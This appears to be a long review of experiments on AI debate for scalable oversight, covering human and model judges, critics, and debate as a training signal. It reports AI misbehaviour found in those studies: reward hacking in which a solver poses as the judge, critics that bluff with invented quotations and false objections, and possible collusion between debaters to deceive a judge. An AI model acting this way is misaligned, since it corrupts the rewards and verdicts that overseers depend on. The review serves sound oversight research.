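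The team also asked participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered. For example, after reading the debate on American policy, they might have to say what kind of flight was involved in an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the statement they had seen before the debate. Carro's team takes this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

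On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debates and from 57 to 73 after consultancies, where the increase was less justified. In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, but accuracy was 75.0% among the 28% who gave a confidence of at least 85. Confidence is therefore useful for deciding which verdicts to discard, though a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong.

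### Three judges instead of one

One way to improve on a single unreliable judge is to ask several. The team formed 72 groups of three participants who had separately read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. Accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each participant's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The weighting added two correct verdicts out of 72, too few to show that it is better than a plain majority.

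Majority voting magnifies the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If three people judge independently and each is right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right about 61% of the time. If each is right 44.4% of the time, that falls to about 42%. The results roughly matched this pattern. Groups in which most members began with the false general belief improved from 19.4% to 41.7% after the debate, but their majority vote was still usually wrong.

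Khan's judges were much more accurate individually, at 88% after debate. When his team pooled up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%.

In another part of the 2026 experiment, small groups read the debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which stayed at about 63%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People can persuade each other in a discussion, which can make their mistakes less independent than if they had only voted.

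### The same debates with model judges

Carro's team also gave the debates to models, which is much cheaper than paying people. The results were mixed.

| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

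Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 came close to significance (p = 0.068), and that model did no better after consultancy. Most of these models could already recall the facts, so a debate gave them little new information and could lead them to abandon a right answer.

According to the first column of the table, someone who simply asked GPT-4o which statement was true would have been right about 86% of the time, far more often than the people who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model. This doesn't refute debate, which is meant for models that nobody can trust to answer honestly, but it illustrates why Recchia and colleagues want experimenters to compare debate with a model that argues for the answer it actually favours.

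To make room for improvement, the team instructed some of the model judges to begin with a true or false belief about the general topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered somewhat from a false belief, going from 3.5% to 20.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, becoming more attached to the false belief after hearing the case against it. The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the judge both to hold the belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Giving model judges human-like backgrounds and beliefs had helped in the COVID-19 experiment, where judges with them were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without them.

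Voting among people showed only slight signs of a problem that was clear in panels of models. When seven judges from a mix of models discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and when three copies had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to adopt the majority's answer. In panels of three that did not have to agree, a lone copy with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone copy with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

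## Debates judged by weaker models

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues took months to collect about 400 sessions, all on one reading-comprehension dataset. Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge strong ones instead, which let them use nine datasets and make about five million model calls. With model judges, experimenters can also adjust the capability gap by keeping the same debaters and swapping in a weaker or stronger judge.

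Weak models and people have different weaknesses. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people gained from debates about facts that most of the model judges had already learned. Kenton's team also suspects that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, because developers train and test them mainly on answering questions directly. So experiments with model judges can compare protocols under equal conditions, but they can't establish that people would follow the arguments.

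In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the reward instead of a person. The model is then the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a human, so its own mistakes are the ones that matter.

### Four judges and nine datasets

In 2024, Kenton's team had copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models, debate two possible answers over three rounds. The experiments used nine datasets. Three contained questions about articles hidden from the judge. Five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one used questions with images.

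Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with direct answering, it did much less well:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

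On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either. The one success without a hidden article is weak evidence, since a p-value of 0.037 is unremarkable among this many comparisons. All the judges, even Gemma 7B, did better when they could read the article than after a debate about it.

Most changes to the procedure made little difference. One round of debate worked as well as three, and picking the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help. Telling the judge to reason step by step had no effect or made it less accurate. Kenton's team suggests that a weak judge's reasoning may displace better reasoning from the debaters. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found and appeared mainly when the judge couldn't see the article.

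### Letting the model choose its side

In those comparisons, the experimenters assigned each model the answer it had to defend. This guarantees that some model argues for the wrong answer, but it makes consultancy a poor match for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is like a judge in a consultancy, except that the model has normally picked its own answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that if debate beats assigned consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

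Kenton's team also looked at open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer, and open debate, where one debater defends its preferred answer and the other must oppose it. Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. To study these open versions, the team reused existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's preference.

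Judges in open consultancy believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was no higher than in open consultancy. Accuracy was lower in debate on the hidden-article questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both settings, while weaker judges did worse in debate.

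Two judges with equal accuracy can give very different rewards. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who accepts every answer gives 84 correct verdicts and approves 16 wrong answers. A second judge, who also hears an opponent, accepts 75 of the 84 right answers and rejects 9 of the 16 wrong ones. This judge also gives 84 correct verdicts but approves only 7 wrong answers. In training, the second judge would reward fewer than half as many mistakes, but would also withhold reward from 9 right answers.

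### Measuring the advantage of honesty

Pallavi Sudhir's team argues that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A protocol in which the judge always believes the answer the model picks would provide no oversight. But in a trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be more accurate under this protocol than under almost any other.

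The proposed alternative is the agent score difference. Experimenters run the protocol twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes the model each time. With p(true) and p(false) for these two probabilities, the score is

log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge gives the honest model a probability of 0.8 and the lying one 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge that accepts every claim gives both a probability of 1, so the score is 0. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

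The team tried this on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, which the judge lacked. The scores used a variant based on the Brier score, which equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
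| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scores higher than direct answering here, though by a modest margin and in a small test. The low scores for consultancy are more striking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that a judge who converses with the model becomes easier to manipulate. That may be true, but the consultants also had different instructions, which told them that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Interpreting any of these scores also requires assuming that a model told to lie behaves like one that wants to.

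### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without hidden information or forced positions. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, without seeing each other's speech from the same round, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, with the same proposer and no critic.

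The problems came from 976 programming contest tasks and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. Answers are easy to check by running tests on the code or comparing the grid with the correct one.

The team measured success by macro-F1 because judges tend to agree with whoever speaks to them. For right answers, F1 is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of right answers the judge approves, b is the number of wrong answers it approves and c is the number of right answers it rejects. A second F1 applies the same formula to wrong answers and rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

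The table gives results for five pairings of debaters and judge. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own instead of summarising what it had read.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
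| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

Simpler instructions to the judge halved the first gain to 7.3 points, because consultancy then worked better.

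Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. The critic could give the judge something specific to look at, such as an input on which the program fails.

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than just repeat it. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the two that didn't. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge alone, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better.

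All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairings that gained nothing, so this advantage can't by itself explain why the other pairings gained. It helps only if the judge doesn't already have it.

A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as one that read the whole debate. In the pairings that gained, the two judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This finding covers only verdicts at answer time, and rebuttals might still be useful in training.

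Elasky's team calls its condition a hypothesis, because five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the code was, so the comparison can't fully separate the critic's advantage from general differences in ability.

### Checking or copying

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairings on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, bringing the total to eight. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. But the mathematics results look different when compared with another important baseline, a judge who sees the solution without any speeches.

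| Mathematics, debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Hearing the proposer defend its solution made all of these judges perform worse than seeing the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate only brought performance back to the solution-only level. The three earlier gains are more convincing because debate beat the solution-only judge by 15 to 19 points in those cases.

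In the comments on the update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges who give both verdicts about equally often, even if they know nothing. With 60 right and 40 wrong solutions, tossing a coin scores about 0.49, while approving everything scores 0.375. Elasky and colleagues replied with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right solutions approved and the share of wrong ones rejected. Any judge who knows nothing scores 50% on this measure. The three original gains were still 13 to 14 points, so the objection doesn't overturn them.

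The same commenter thought the protocol was a more elaborate form of grading rather than an adversarial debate, because the critic isn't required to take the opposing side. That seems right, so these results are better evidence about critics than about the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

The update also casts doubt on how much the judges check. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how often it reached the right verdict, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Still, the same judge appeared to do its own checking in 98% of its correct verdicts. Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping". Critic and judge always came from the same family of models, so they may also share blind spots.

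### Two models that settle their own dispute

If a weak judge mostly follows the stronger models, the protocol could try to improve what they agree on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, does this with a method borrowed from human mediation. Two strong models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step the disagreement depends on, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

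The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models had given different answers, exactly one of them correct. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debate condition, neither model could change its answer. In double consultancy, each model argued separately and the judge read both arguments.

| Percentage correct | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
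|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better of the two models, no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Judges scored 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, and disagreement resolution won in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and datasets. But the comparison makes disagreement resolution look better than it was. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Debate narrowed the options to two but didn't help these judges choose between them. Always believing Claude or Kimi would have scored slightly higher than the judges did after disagreement resolution.

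The judge had little influence in the new protocol. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, neither was left to argue against it. This happened often on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude alone answered 64% of the disputed questions correctly, but after Claude and GPT-4o had discussed them, the judges got only about 38% right.

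With stronger judges, cooperation lost its advantage, and debate did about three points better. Cooperation is a sensible way to pool what two models know if both try to find the truth, as Jiang's team assumes. But a deceptive model could persuade its partner, and the judge would approve the result.

### How success changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in ability. They treat it as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat oversight. Each model gets an Elo score in each role, as in chess. If the Houdini's score is E(H) and the Guard's is E(G), the Guard wins with probability

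1 / (1 + 10^((E(H) − E(G))/400)).

The Guard has a one in two chance of winning when the scores are equal and a one in eleven chance when its score is 400 points lower. Engels's team then compared these scores with each model's general ability, also expressed as an Elo score.

Their debate game follows Kenton's design, with the Guard as judge and the Houdinis as debaters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models made better judges, while more capable debaters scored about the same as weaker ones. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, but on a fourth, more capable judges did little better. The debaters' result is encouraging. The judges' improvement is harder to interpret, because a more capable model also knows more of the answers before the debate begins.

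Engels and colleagues used these curves to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is more likely to succeed if it is smaller, but smaller steps mean more of them, and all have to succeed. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of bridging a general gap of 400 points was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, which involved finding a hidden traitor, spotting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated escape. All four estimates fall for stronger systems.

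Debate leads partly because a judge choosing between two answers wins a single debate half the time by guessing, whereas a very weak Guard in the other games can lose almost every time. A success rate of 51.7% would still be far too low for overseeing a dangerous system. The estimate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and Engels's team warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

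### Debaters who all expect to win

Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how sure they are of each point, which could help a weak judge if the stated confidence were reliable. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 debates on policy motions. After each of its three speeches, each debater privately bet on its chance of winning.

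Exactly one side wins each debate, so the average bet across all debaters should be 50%. Instead, it was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves, their average bet rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Instructing the models to consider how their opponent might win reduced the increase to about three points.

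College debaters are overconfident too. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, they put their chance of winning at about 65%. Prasad and Nguyen's own experiment measured confidence in winning, not in being right, and its motions had no correct answer. The jury models often disagreed with each other, and the same model sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

The disagreement-resolution experiment suggests that confidence about facts may be no better. Its models rated their confidence as high, medium or low, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 75%, 50% and 25%. They report squared errors of about 0.1 when a model settled on the right answer and about 0.5 when it settled on the wrong one, and describe the models as well calibrated in the first case. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so these figures mostly show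 that the models reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong.

### What predicts whether a weak judge gains

The size of the capability gap between debaters and judge is a poor predictor of whether debate helps. In the code experiments by Elasky's team, the larger Qwen debaters solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than their judge, and the gpt-oss debaters solved 8.7 points more than theirs. Debate clearly helped the larger Qwen pairing's judge but not the gpt-oss judge. The judge in the smaller Qwen pairing gained nothing, although the gap was wider, at 13 points. Gemma 7B, the weakest of Kenton's judges and so the one with the widest gap, didn't gain even when the debaters had an article that it couldn't see.

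The critic's advantage over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones predicts the results better. This also fits Kenton's finding that Gemini Pro 1.5, as a judge, gained nothing from debates between copies of itself unless the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. A developer could measure this advantage before relying on debate, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, by testing the critic and judge on questions with known answers. For questions whose answers nobody knows, the developer would have to assume that the critic still has the advantage.

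A judge can benefit from such a critic without understanding it. Suppose the judge alone assesses 70% of solutions correctly and the critic assesses 85% correctly. By copying the critic, the judge reaches 85%. If the critic starts to mislead the judge on one in five of the solutions it assesses correctly, the copying judge's accuracy falls to 68%, which is lower than if it had judged alone. A judge who checked each objection could reject some of the misleading ones, but none of these experiments included a critic that had learned through training to mislead its judge.

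## Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Most later experiments instead told existing models or people to debate and measured how often the judge was right.

A protocol can pass that kind of test and still fail in training, because rewarding a model for winning may train away its good habits. Suppose that when a solution is correct, a critic concedes 95% of the time and makes a false objection the other 5%. If the judge rejects correct solutions 5% of the time after a concession and 30% of the time after a false objection, it rejects only about 6% of them overall. But false objections win six times as often as concessions, so a critic trained to win will learn to object every time, and the judge will then reject 30% of correct solutions. If training also makes the objections more convincing,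 the judge will reject even more.

Debate training succeeds mainly if the model's own answers become more accurate. The judge's accuracy matters only because the reward depends on it.

### First attempts to train debaters

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model on hidden-passage debates. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and earned more reward the more strongly the judge favoured its answer. The judge was another version of Claude 2, which learned from the correct answers while the debaters trained. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%. For any given judge, though, accuracy was not strongly linked to the debaters' skill. The gain therefore seems to have come from training the judge, which requires knowing the correct answers.

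In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the first clear gain from training the debaters. They had a small Llama 3 model write two versions of a speech for the same side, played the debate out from each, and trained the model to favor the version that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Consultants trained in a similar way became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

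The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, which probably explains much of the gain. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply.

Both teams told each debater which answer to defend, so neither experiment could show whether this training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

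### Alice, Bob and a judge that never learns

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind reported an experiment using mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both debaters under different instructions. As Alice, it reasoned in private and then wrote a solution ending in a final answer. As Bob, it read the solution and wrote a critique. In some runs, Alice could then write a rebuttal. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the exchange and judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge did not learn during training, so the debaters could keep exploiting any weakness it had at the start.

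The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, which gave the team the capability gap they wanted.

The judge ruled on each exchange eight times. Alice's reward, r, was the share of those verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Bob's critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward for exceeding it.

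To train one turn of the debate, the system generated several versions of that turn from the same starting point, played each through to a verdict and compared the rewards. If Alice wrote several solutions to one problem and only some survived Bob's critiques, the model learned to write more solutions like the ones that survived. About half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and the other half trained Bob's critiques.

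The team compared debate with two other kinds of training. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which Alice wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it without hearing from Bob. In the second, Alice earned reward only when her answer matched the true one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. Apart from that run, the team used ground truth only to measure results on problems kept out of training.

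### Telling better mathematics from better persuasion

A rising reward is ambiguous, because Alice may have improved at mathematics or at convincing the judge. To tell the two apart, the team tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let a be the number of right answers the judge approves, b the wrong answers it approves, c the right answers it rejects and d the wrong answers it rejects. Then

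MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. In this invented example, Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after she learns to fool the judge:

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
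| After | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The MCC also falls if Bob learns to make the judge reject right answers. The DeepMind team therefore treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. But the MCC may also fall without reward hacking, because when a model stops making obvious mistakes, only subtle ones remain, and the judge may do worse on those.

In the baseline, however, the reward kept rising while both the MCC and Alice's accuracy fell, which left little room for an innocent explanation. Alice had learned to add commentary to her solutions, posing as the judge or as Bob. This commentary appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

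The MCC stayed stable for much longer when Bob was in the game. Alice's late solutions did not contain the fake commentary, although she still skipped steps and occasionally said a problem was flawed.

Bob's behavior changed much as one would expect from the reward. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of his late objections identified steps Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

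### A slightly higher peak that lasts

Debate also raised the best accuracy Alice reached on problems kept out of training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers beat the judge alone by 4.7 points, and debate beat the judge alone by 2.1, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. This percentage is uncertain because the team trained on true answers only once. It would be 57% if that run had peaked one point lower and 37% if one point higher.

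The improvement over the baseline is based on four debate runs and three baseline runs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The team considers it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate but declined in the baseline. The choice of when to stop training therefore mattered much less under debate. The peaks in the table are the best moments of each run, and the team needed the true answers to find them. A developer training a model to do open-ended research has no such answers and sees only a rising reward, which looks like a good reason to continue. The baseline would therefore probably be well past its best when training stopped.

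Part of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player game stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training would delay reward hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless. The best evidence against this explanation comes from matches between versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. After about 40% of the run, neither seemed to be improving consistently against the other, and Alice's accuracy had levelled off without falling. Training a baseline at the same slow pace for long enough to peak would test the explanation more directly.

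The team also tried two simpler remedies without an opponent, and both did worse than the baseline. The first showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, hoping that a correct one would expose an incorrect one. Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster. The second remedy required Alice to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, but her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The team suspects that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

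### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Brown-Cohen and Kenton wanted to see what happens when a judge depends more on the debaters, so they took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. This made the judge unlikely to solve the problems itself.

The baseline failed sooner with this judge. Adding Bob's critique kept the judge's verdicts closer to the truth and made Alice more accurate, and adding Alice's rebuttal improved both further. With all three turns, accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge after two. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

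The debates themselves were less encouraging. Bob mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. In her rebuttals, Alice adopted the same bold type, capital letters and accusations. The weak judge nevertheless examined the mathematics more closely when it saw all three turns, and Alice's first answers were better. The team calls this tentative evidence for extra turns, but admits that neither debater's later behaviour was what they had hoped for.

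In another test, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in her solution. Training on the judge's verdicts then taught her to ignore it, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without it. This happened with and without Bob, but her peak was higher and the judge stayed more accurate with him. In some runs with the weak judge, the team told Bob to mislead as well. Bob kept inventing errors and the judge did worse, but Alice's accuracy still recovered.

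A model easily unlearns an instruction when obeying it reduces its reward. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct, but the team leaves testing this for future work.

### When the critic learns to bluff

Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a similar experiment, also from 2026, in which Wells and co-authors trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned nearly every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second.

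Solutions improved under such a judge because training depends on how one attempt compares with other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, its verdicts are not trustworthy, but right solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, so the model learns to write more of them. This training signal disappears if the critic is so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, because right and wrong solutions then earn the same reward.

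The DeepMind team attributes much of the difference between the two studies to the difficulty of the problems. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. The DeepMind team believes this is why Wells's team made the problems harder by limiting the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to reason within that limit. A critic that can already spot most errors also has little left to learn except rhetoric, whereas DeepMind's model still had a lot of mathematics to learn in both roles.

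Word limits are probably at least as important. In preliminary runs without them, DeepMind's Bob learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers by writing longer and longer critiques, and soon won on almost every problem. So the DeepMind team saw much the same failure as Wells's team, with different models and harder problems, until they limited the length of Bob's critiques. Speaking last doesn't explain the difference, because Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment.

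Carro and colleagues, who were not involved in either study, describe debate as a promising way to train models but write that preventing exploitation of the judge "remains an open challenge".

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Full training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict their outcomes. Its 2026 study imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, for some tests, 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model scored the results. The team then drew several solutions from the pool and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection.

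The pressure depends on how many solutions are in each draw. In a pool of N solutions, with the worst ranked 1 and the best ranked N, the chance that a draw of n selects the solution ranked k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that nothing in the draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that everything in it ranks below k. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when one is drawn and an 18% chance when ten are drawn. The team could apply the same pressure to the critic by keeping the critique that left the solution with the lowest score.

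The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater on 28 questions, divided among programming problems, grid puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. When the team selected programs by the judge's score alone, the judge approved more of them but fewer were correct. Selecting puzzle answers the same way raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. A rebuttal improved it further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where letting the model think longer about its own solution worked better than debate.

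Selecting the strongest critiques, however, added no measurable gain over using ordinary ones. If this holds in real training, a developer could use a fixed critic instead of training one that learns to bluff. Arcadia Alignment treats the issue as open because there were few questions and small effects were hard to separate from noise. The critics also could not reason privately, so they often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them.

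In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, Alice did no better than in the baseline, and sometimes did worse, when the critic, Bob, was kept fixed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concluded that Bob has to train alongside her.

The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N selection can choose only from what an untrained model already writes, and a solution that poses as the judge might not appear once in 50 attempts. Training can gradually make such a trick more common until it appears in nearly every solution. Such tricks also carry over between questions. When DeepMind's team trained on only a fifth of the problems, what the model learned from true answers carried over to new problems much less well, while what it learned about pleasing the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the particular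 question. A fixed critic might cope with an untrained model's errors but fail against tricks that develop during training.

### What a word limit costs

Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the content of Bob's critiques is perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work. Even with limits on his visible text, Bob used capital letters and told the judge that it must reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw. Without those limits, accuracy collapsed. They think Bob has a built-in advantage because he can tailor his critique to a finished solution, while Alice has to prepare for any objection he might raise.

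The team is willing to accept some dishonesty from Bob. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth, and they keep only Alice's first answer after training. This is reasonable as long as right solutions still earn more reward than wrong ones. But the same network plays both roles, and discarding Bob's critiques does not undo what the network learned by writing them. The team uses debate mainly because they fear that a model rewarded for cheating in training will come to cheat more generally. Rewarding Bob for invented quotations seems to carry some of the same risk, and measuring Alice's accuracy at mathematics wouldn't reveal whether the model had become more prone to cheating.

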